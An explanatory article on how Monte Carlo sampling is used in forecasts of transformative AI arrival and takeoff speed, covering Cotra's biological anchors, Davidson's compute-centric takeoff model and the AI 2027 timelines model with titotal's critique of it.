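# Monte Carlo sampling in forecasts of AI arrival and takeoff

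## How random sampling turns uncertain inputs into a distribution of dates

Monte Carlo sampling shows how uncertainty in a calculation's inputs affects its result. A computer runs the calculation thousands of times, each time with randomly drawn inputs, and collects the results. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann developed the method in the 1940s for weapons research at Los Alamos, and it is now routine in engineering, finance and the natural sciences. Since 2020, several researchers have used it to forecast when AI will reach some stated level. The most ambitious of these levels is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The main examples are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020), Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and the forecast behind the scenario AI 2027 (2025).

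The result is a distribution of dates, with some probability of arrival by 2028, a higher probability by 2032, and usually a long tail of late years. Its shape depends on choices that aren't visible in a headline figure, and most of them are simple enough to work through by hand.

### What the models measure

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By the time of Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a better system each year. To account for this, Davidson uses effective compute, which is the physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. One FLOP with 2025 algorithms, for example, might count as ten with 2020 algorithms.

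Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. Davidson measures it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them.

A time horizon describes what an AI can do by the length of the tasks it completes. If it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this measure. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, extrapolates it and cites METR's finding that requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon about fivefold.

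### From an interval to a draw

The forecaster starts with a model, a set of equations that turns input numbers into one date, and assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input. For each draw, the computer takes one random value from each distribution, runs the equations on those values and stores the resulting date. After thousands of draws, it sorts the dates. Half of them fall before the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles bound the 80% interval, and the share that fall before 2031 is the modelled probability of arrival before 2031. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the research group Epoch AI, summarises 10,000 such draws from Epoch's implementation of Davidson's model.

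Some combinations of Davidson's sampled inputs implied, contrary to present conditions, that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. When this happened, the program redrew most of the inputs until they no longer implied it.

Hardly any input comes with enough data to fix its distribution. Forecasters often state an 80% interval instead and fit a lognormal to it: a distribution whose logarithm is bell-shaped, so that values are positive and the upper tail is long. The two ends of the interval settle everything else. On a logarithmic scale the median lies halfway between them, which makes it their geometric mean:

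median = √(low × high)

The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve each lie 1.28 standard deviations from its centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 2.56.

Lifland estimated the time horizon an AI would need to do all of a leading AI company's coding, far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. His interval ran from 1 month to 1,200 years of human working time. His median was the geometric mean of those endpoints, 10 years, whereas their ordinary midpoint is about 600 years. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2). Here that comes to more than 10,000 years, well beyond the 90th percentile, because of a few enormous values in the tail.

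Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* replaces lognormals with log-uniform distributions, which spread probability evenly on a log scale between two limits. For nearly every input, Davidson joined two log-uniform pieces at his best guess, with half the probability on each side. His draws therefore always fall within the stated range, whereas a lognormal puts a tenth of its draws above its 80% interval and a tenth below.

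### A worked example

Suppose that the best AI has a time horizon of 1 hour, and that the milestone requires 1,000 hours, with an 80% interval of 100 to 10,000. The time horizon doubles every 6 months, with an interval of 3 to 12. (The numbers are invented.) The model is one line:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

With both inputs at their medians, the AI needs log₂(1,000), or 9.97, doublings of 6 months each, which take about 60 months. A Monte Carlo simulation draws both inputs at random many times. One draw might pair a requirement of 3,000 hours with a doubling time of 4 months, which gives 11.6 doublings and 46 months. Another might pair 400 hours with 9 months, which gives 78 months. If the two inputs are independent, many thousands of draws have a median of about 58 months, a mean of about 69 and an 80% interval of about 26 to 125.

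Uncertainty about the doubling time affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the requirement. The requirement is uncertain by a factor of 100, but taking the logarithm reduces this to a factor of two, between 6.6 and 13.3 doublings. The doubling time is uncertain by a factor of four, which changes the time to arrival by the same factor. In larger models nobody can see each input's effect by inspection, so forecasters test for it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) plots the median date against each input in turn while sampling the others. The inputs for diminishing returns to software research and for how slowly automation spreads delayed the date most, and the rest had modest effects.

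### The most likely year, the median and the mean

In the example, the distribution peaks (its mode) at about 41 months, in the fourth year from now. The median falls in the fifth year and the mean in the sixth. The three differ because slow doubling can delay arrival by a decade or more, while fast doubling can bring it forward by a few years at most. The late draws raise the mean a lot, the median less, and the mode hardly at all. Even the most likely year holds only about 16% of the draws.

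Real forecasts are skewed in the same way, and this has caused confusion. In one of the two models that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025, Lifland's most likely year for the coding milestone was 2027, but his median was December 2028. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50), he said that the team had seen 2027 as close to the modal year for the scenario's takeoff, while the lead author's median had already moved later by publication. When the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them and conceded that the group had not displayed its new mode or its old medians prominently.

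That correction also makes the median of the draws differ from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. In the invented example these are 58 and 60 months, close enough to ignore the difference. In Davidson's model the best-guess inputs give a takeoff of about 5 years, while the median of the draws is about 3 years. Part of the difference comes from the redrawing, which removed combinations with a long distance left to cover. The rest comes from draws in which AI research is easier to automate than the wider economy.

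Subtracting one median date from another does not reliably give the median time between them. *Monte Carlo analysis* reports that, with Davidson's inputs, the median year is 2038.3 for 20% automation and 2043.3 for full automation. Those dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years and the mean is 5.1. The program ranks each quantity separately, so the middle draw for one date is usually not the middle draw for the other. The takeoff figures also leave out the draws in which full automation comes after 2100, about 11% of the total. Calculating a mean date would require a specific date for each of those draws, but the median date stays the same however late they are. This is a good reason to prefer the median for forecasts where the milestone may never arrive.

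### Inputs that move together

So far the requirement and the doubling time were independent, so a draw with a high requirement was no more likely than any other to have slow doubling. But they might well be related, because if AI is harder to build than people think, the requirement could be high and the doubling slow. The table gives the result in months for independent inputs and for the two extremes.

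| Relation between requirement and doubling time | Median | Mean | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58 | 69 | 26 to 125 |
| Perfectly correlated (high requirement, slow doubling) | 60 | 79 | 20 to 159 |
| Perfectly opposed (high requirement, fast doubling) | 60 | 59 | 40 to 79 |

The median barely moves, but the width of the interval changes more than threefold between the extremes. When the inputs are independent, a bad value of one is often drawn with a good value of the other, and the two partly cancel. So if inputs are related in the way shown in the table's second row, a forecaster who treats them as independent will tend to publish an interval that is too narrow.

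Making correlated draws is a solved problem. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* describes a technique from 1982 that pairs values by their rank, so each input keeps its own distribution. Choosing the correlations is harder, since they are usually guesses too. Davidson assumed that spending on different areas of AI would rise together, but later thought he had overestimated the correlations and so exaggerated the extreme outcomes. He noted that the hard limits on his inputs had the opposite effect.

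Correlation matters again when a forecast adds up successive delays, as one of the Lifland and Jurkovic models does. If two independent delays each have a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 1 to 36 months, their medians add to 12 months, but the median of their total is about 17 months. Each delay can be at most 6 months shorter than its median but years longer, so a short delay cannot make up for a long one.

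The median of the total must be higher than 12 months unless the delays are perfectly correlated. An arithmetic mean is never below a geometric mean, so for delays X and Y, X + Y is at least 2√(XY), which has a median of exactly 12 months. Adding a best guess for each stage therefore usually gives too early a date, even according to the forecaster's own intervals. Lifland and Jurkovic drew most of their delays with a positive correlation, reasoning that the difficulties probably go together. Compared with independent delays, this lowers the median of the total somewhat and lengthens its tail.

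### What more draws can and cannot fix

Running the invented example twice will give two slightly different medians because of sampling error. A probability p estimated from n draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which is about 0.7 percentage points for 5,000 draws and a probability near one half. In the example, that is roughly 0.6 of a month on the median. Using four times as many draws would halve the error. Lifland warned about this error when he listed the effects of his May 2025 changes, each from 5,000 simulations, saying the figures were not precise to within a month or two. Several of the effects were only one month, so they could be noise.

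Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, taking the equations as given. Sampling carries this doubt through to the date but doesn't reduce it, however many draws are taken, so the result is only as good as the intervals chosen for the inputs. Some of those intervals are based on little evidence. One input in Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* depends on how quickly trained judges can tell human text from a model's. The staff took an internal poll to estimate it, fitted a lognormal with a median of 53.1 and 15th and 85th percentiles of 9.84 and 290, and called the input perhaps the most subjective of all. The AI Futures Project likewise warns in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that data support only some of the input values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

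Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's equations. The invented model keeps the doubling time constant, whatever value is drawn. If doublings in fact get faster, every sampled date will be too late, and the error won't be visible in the spread of results. The choice of equations can matter more than any input. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median for the full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years, and the group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence. One check is to build a second model with different equations. METR built a much simpler one and judged the AI Futures Project's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications", though two models can be wrong in the same way if they share an assumption.

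A forecaster can include some of this doubt in the sampling by using a mixture of several equations. The forecaster gives each equation a probability, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities at the start of every draw, before it draws the other inputs. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% more. With the median inputs of the invented example, these three equations give arrival after about 60, 39 and 95 months respectively. The choice of equation alone moves the date by years, and the mixed distribution includes that spread.

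Forecasters choose the probabilities in a mixture by judgment, however, and the simulation never samples an equation that nobody thought to include. Forecasters therefore often adjust the sampled distribution by hand and publish the result as their all-things-considered forecast. For the December 2025 model, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for "unknown model limitations and mistakes" and a possible shortage of training data.

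## Models that start from the computing power needed

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) from the same two parts as the invented example in the last section, a requirement and a rate of progress towards it. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and then projected when an AI project could afford that much. Davidson later kept the requirement and replaced the projection with a model in which AI speeds up its own development.

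### Six biological anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no direct evidence of how much computation training one would require. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several defensible answers, and she worked out six, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds (32 years). Cotra multiplied this figure by roughly 1,000 because AI systems need far more data than children do. GPT-3's training text amounted to about 100 lifetimes of reading. The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a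 nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

For the other four anchors, Cotra estimated the size of the model and the amount of training it would need:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires. It grows with the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) raised to a power of about 0.8.

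Three of these four are neural network anchors, and they differ only in H. Cotra gave the short horizon a range of 1 to 1,000 seconds, the medium horizon 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long horizon 12 days to 32 years. A model that answers customer service calls gets feedback within minutes, while one that must learn new professions might get a single useful signal per subjective year. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor also has a horizon of years, but she set its parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁴ for the neural network anchors.

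Each anchor is a probability distribution because Cotra multiplied uncertain quantities together. No company had yet built such a system, so in all six distributions she ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP, which DeepMind had already used on its game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

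| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

The weights are judgments, and Cotra thought it 80% likely that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but could see how someone else would say a third. The combined distribution is a mixture of the kind described in the last section. Its median is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, and it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

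Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, didn't trust any of these analogies and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. David Roodman mainly criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach, in a review summarised in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. The anchors are rival theories about one number, and no one could tell from the evidence available in 2020 whether that number was 10³¹ or 10³⁸.

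Scott Alexander (2026) noted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so the strangest ones matter less than they seem to. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized AI with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates. Yudkowsky's doubt must therefore be about that central anchor and whether the brain's computation is any guide to what an AI needs.

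### From a requirement to a date

To get a date, Cotra projected how much computation a project could buy each year. According to Epoch AI's summary, she projected that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

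Each projection is a single path, so every year has one figure for affordable computation. The probability of TAI by that year is the share of the requirement distribution below that figure. If a project could buy 10³⁰ FLOP and algorithms had become ten times more efficient since 2020, the probability would be the share below 10³¹ FLOP, which includes half of the short-horizon anchor, most of the lifetime anchor and a little of the others.

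The resulting probability of TAI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 10th percentile was 2031, the median was 2052, and the 90th percentile fell after 2100. Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if all six anchors were too low, so the probability could never pass 90%, however cheap computation became.

All the spread in these dates comes from uncertainty about how much computing power is needed. Barnett's main objection, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), was that the final distribution left out Cotra's uncertainty about prices, algorithms and spending. He also thought she was too optimistic about prices, since one analysis had found them halving only every 3.5 years over the previous decade. A millionfold fall takes about 20 halvings, which is 50 years at Cotra's rate and 70 at the slower one. Cotra had described her price,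 algorithm and spending inputs as "much more tentative and unstable" than the anchors, and had published conservative and aggressive alternatives.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticism but defended using the model to bound the date of TAI. He agreed that nobody was likely to build TAI with one enormous brute-force training run, and that Cotra had left out obviously important factors such as the supply of training data. But on her projections, by 2060 a project could afford almost any training run that TAI might plausibly need, and by 2100 it could match the computation of evolution. He would therefore be surprised if TAI arrived much later. He put the probability of TAI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

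This fairly answers the complaint that the anchors are unrealistic, because a bound only requires the true figure to be below the top of the range. It doesn't answer Barnett's objection that, under Cotra's conservative assumptions, evolution's total stays well out of reach this century. The year in which the top of the range becomes affordable depends on the three projected paths. The bound on early dates is even weaker. Karnofsky was skeptical of probabilities above 50% by 2036, partly because long-horizon training looked unaffordable by then, but a breakthrough or faster growth would undermine that reasoning.

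### What other forecasters put in

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave some idea of how much the fixed paths matter. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of its questions resembled Cotra's inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the institute, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing its requirement distribution.

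| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for spending on that run to double, over the long term | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

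The probability of affordable TAI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The slower growth of spending delayed the median most, followed by the slower fall in prices. Reasonable-looking changes to inputs that Cotra had fixed could therefore move the median by 40 years, which supports Barnett's complaint.

The comparison is rough. The tournament asked about the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, and the tournament's question about algorithms covered only one image-recognition task. The superforecasters also may not have believed the model. When the organisers asked them directly, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model gave about 35% with the superforecasters' inputs.

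The tournament forecasters' short-term predictions proved too low. By 2023 a dollar already bought more computation than either they or Cotra had predicted for the mid-2020s, and the most expensive training run had already passed the $35 million they expected for 2024. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* called Cotra's forecast for the cost of the largest run by 2025 a bit too aggressive and the tournament forecasters' much too conservative. By then Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

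### Letting AI speed up its own development

Cotra's projections for hardware and algorithms don't account for AI doing any of the research. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added this effect. He used her distribution for the computation required, with two changes. His endpoint, AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, is more demanding than TAI, so he assumed it would need ten times the computation. He also cut the probability of needing more computation than evolution from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is about 10³⁶ FLOP (with 2020 algorithms according to the report, though the published results give 2022).

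Davidson then treated takeoff as a distance to cover at a changing speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

The evidence on the size of this gap is thin and supports different estimates. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Among humans, larger brains go with slightly higher IQ, and extrapolating that relationship "heroically", as he put it, gives a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. If short-horizon training is enough for a fifth of tasks but the rest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

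Speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson estimated that human investment alone would produce average growth of about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks gave 12 years, and adding automation reduced this to about five.

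The program models automation as a feedback loop. At each time step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can perform with it. In the best-guess case, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. The program then calculates how much this automation adds to research and to the world economy, raises software quality, hardware quality and spending accordingly, and starts the next step with a larger training run.

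The size of the boost follows from a standard economic model of automation. If AI takes over a fraction x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − x). AI can also do far more of its share than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this raises output. With Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck, the most that output can be multiplied by is 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. Automating 20% of research tasks would therefore multiply research output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating half by between 2 and 8.

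The median date in Davidson's sampled results is 2043, about ten years before Cotra's 2053, even though Davidson's milestone is harder to reach. In comparable best-guess runs, AI's help with research and growth accounts for about six years of the difference, and faster growth in spending accounts for about two.

If the total requirement stays the same, a wider gap means a slower takeoff, but the loop also makes the finish earlier because useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up the remaining work. So an input value that looks aggressive for takeoff speed can be conservative for the arrival date.

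### Davidson's sampled results

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation with two versions of the training requirement. The standard version has a median of 10³⁶ FLOP, and the aggressive version, for readers who found that too high, has a median of about 10³¹ FLOP. The takeoff columns cover only the draws that reach full automation before 2100, which are 89% of all draws in the standard version.

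| Percentile | Full automation, standard | Full automation, aggressive | Takeoff in years, standard | Takeoff in years, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median compute requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by about ten years and removes most of the late tail. It also shortens takeoff, since a smaller total requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. AI that needs less compute also arrives while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a company can scale up quickly by using more of them.

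Davidson also varied each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap. The penalty for running research in parallel (doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress) and the returns to software research came next. Both are part of a treatment of research effort that the AI Futures Project later reused. Three inputs ranked lower: how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much unautomated tasks hold research back, and how well longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run.

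An input can rank high on such a list because the result is sensitive to it or because its range is wide, and both are true of the training requirement. The ranking is a problem for the forecast because the two most important inputs rest on biological analogies and on guesses about how many more GPT-sized jumps are needed.

Davidson adjusted the sampled distribution. The simulation leaves out the supply of training data and any delay in putting AI to use, so he generally lengthened takeoff by about 30%. He also added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because capabilities might jump suddenly. His median stayed at three years, but his 80% interval widened from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

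### How the growth assumptions turned out

It's too early to score the forecast arrival dates, but five years of data are enough to check the growth rates. Alexander checked them using figures the analyst John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute in the largest training runs to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year.

Underestimated algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the whole shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. They were close on spending and on the price of computation, and missed a smaller effect from companies training each model for longer.

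Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for TAI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Later research instead suggested that efficiency gains are larger on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy task where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Davidson knew that most measurements showed software doubling in quality every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in using 2.5 years and called the choice conservative.

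The error made both forecasts too late. Cotra's median requirement is about 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020. Closing that gap would take 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander's conclusion that the choice among horizon lengths hardly matters by comparison goes a little far, because the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is almost 13 years of growth at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model and got full automation around 2030, but he had also lowered the training requirement, so faster growth explains only part of the shift.

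Some of the critics look better in hindsight than others. Barnett was right that the fixed paths made the distribution too narrow, but he expected that fixing this would make the dates later. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thought he was right that the result could depend on one or two weakly supported inputs, but wrong about which ones. The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, although they were answering a question about image recognition and their other inputs were too pessimistic.

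Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had also objected to the fixed values, and Alexander suggests that replacing them with distributions might have shown how much depended on algorithmic progress. Sampling alone would not have been enough, though. Davidson sampled the inputs that drive growth but centred his draws on the same slow rate of algorithmic progress, and his standard run still gave only about a 10% chance of full automation by 2030, hardly more than the 8% Cotra gave to TAI.

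## The AI 2027 model and titotal's re-analysis of it

The forecast behind the scenario AI 2027 starts from the measured length of tasks that AI can already complete, whereas Cotra and Davidson started from a guess about how much computation advanced AI would need. Lifland and Jurkovic used this measure to forecast when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, which the scenario places in March 2027. A company has an SC when it can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers on 5% of its computing power, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

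Two months later titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's code in detail. His *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) argued that the model's structure had little justification and that parts of the write-up misdescribed the code. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, paid him $500 for the mistakes he found. They replied at length that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

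### Two methods

The first method, time-horizon extension, resembles the invented example at the start. The best public model in METR's data had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9, as a compromise between METR's long-term figure of 7 months and the 3.5 months it had measured since 2024. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon required for an SC was 10 work-years of 2,000 hours each, and Jurkovic's was about a month and a half.

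Each draw then follows an exponential, superexponential or subexponential curve. Jurkovic weighted them 50%, 40% and 10%, close to Lifland's 45%, 45% and 10%. Lifland later told AXRP that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he had little data to support this and knew that many people disagreed, so he gave the exponential and superexponential curves equal weight.

The program then adds about 4 months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, shortens the wait because AI speeds up AI research, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are better than the public ones METR tests.

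The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR has scored both people and AI systems. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach in eight hours per task. They then divided the difference between an AI scoring 1.5 and an SC into seven gaps, and estimated how many months of progress each would take at the 2024 rate. One gap covers longer tasks, and the other six cover problems such as large codebases, vague instructions and cost. The program samples the gap lengths with a correlation of 0.7 and adds them up.

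FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates for this method. Its medians for the six other gaps add up to about 62 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. The largest difference was in the gap for working without outside feedback such as ready-made tests. FutureSearch put this gap at 18 months and Lifland put it at 6.

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland: median and 80% interval | Jurkovic: median and 80% interval | FutureSearch: median and 80% interval |
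|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### A curve that reaches infinity

Titotal concentrated on the superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With the central doubling time, the wait for n doublings is:

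months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 work-years takes about 16.3 doublings, and reaching Jurkovic's requirement takes about 10. The table gives the time these doublings would take, in months, before any of the adjustments.

| Curve | Lifland's requirement | Jurkovic's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 | 45 |
| Superexponential | 37 | 29 |
| Subexponential | 168 | 72 |

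The superexponential wait never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however large n becomes. At 45 months the time horizon is infinite, and after that the formula gives meaningless values. titotal pointed out that the starting and required horizons don't affect when this happens.

The ceiling removes most of the effect of the required horizon, Lifland's most uncertain input. The ends of his interval, 1 month and 1,200 years, give waits of 42 and 104 months on the exponential curve but 28 and 41 months on the superexponential one. So in almost half of his draws, the date depends mainly on the doubling time and the 10% rate.

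A Reddit user, mambo-12345, got an odd result by starting the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. This adds about 36 doublings, which take 13 more years on the exponential curve but only 8 more months on the superexponential one. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

The AI Futures Project replied that the test should also have used a far longer doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but the required horizon still has little influence on the forecast, even when the starting horizon is 15 minutes.

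Titotal also objected that the model used fixed numbers for the starting horizon and the 10% rate. The authors thought that varying the starting horizon would make little difference. The rate matters more, since with Lifland's requirement the wait is 51 months at a 5% rate and 28 months at 15%. But when Lifland later added uncertainty about the rate, his median moved by only about a month. Faster and slower rates partly cancel in the median, so fixing the rate probably narrowed the distribution more than it shifted it.

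### The case for superexponential growth

The April write-up gave several reasons for the curve, and titotal found all of them weak. One was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. He showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew the argument. Another was that METR had measured faster doubling since 2024. The speed-up could equally be a one-time gain or a move to a faster exponential, and the authors agreed that it was not strong evidence.

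Two conceptual arguments remain, and by December the authors were relying on them. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines the horizon by how long tasks take people. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. In April the authors had doubted this argument, since an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. Titotal thought even a thousand-year horizon was an extraordinary requirement and saw no reason to expect an infinite one.

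The second argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and correcting mistakes, which an AI of that level would already do well. Titotal replied that AI learns from examples, and that short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones.

Even if both arguments are right, they don't establish when the growth speeds up or by how much. Lifland tried to find out by estimating how hard various jumps in time horizon were, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates for the jumps from 1 to 4 hours and from 1 to 4 weeks implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier. His estimates for the jumps from 1 to 4 weeks and from 1 to 4 years implied 30%. No single rate fits both, and he concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short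 horizons relative to long ones. He told AXRP that the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and disagreement about the horizon an SC needs.

### Running the model backwards

Titotal's most productive test was to run the model backward in time. Both methods multiply the speed of algorithmic research by a factor that starts at about 1.1, meaning that AI already speeds it up by 10%. In Lifland's median case, the factor reaches 8.5 when the SC arrives. Without this factor, Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median would have been four years later.

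When extended backwards, the factor falls to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. titotal calculated that this implied research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3% to 30%.

The authors traced the mismatch to a bug, which they disclosed in December 2025. The code interpolated between 1.1 and 8.5 by equal ratios, so halfway to the SC the factor was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5. That would make the halfway value 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, and prevent the factor from ever falling below 1.

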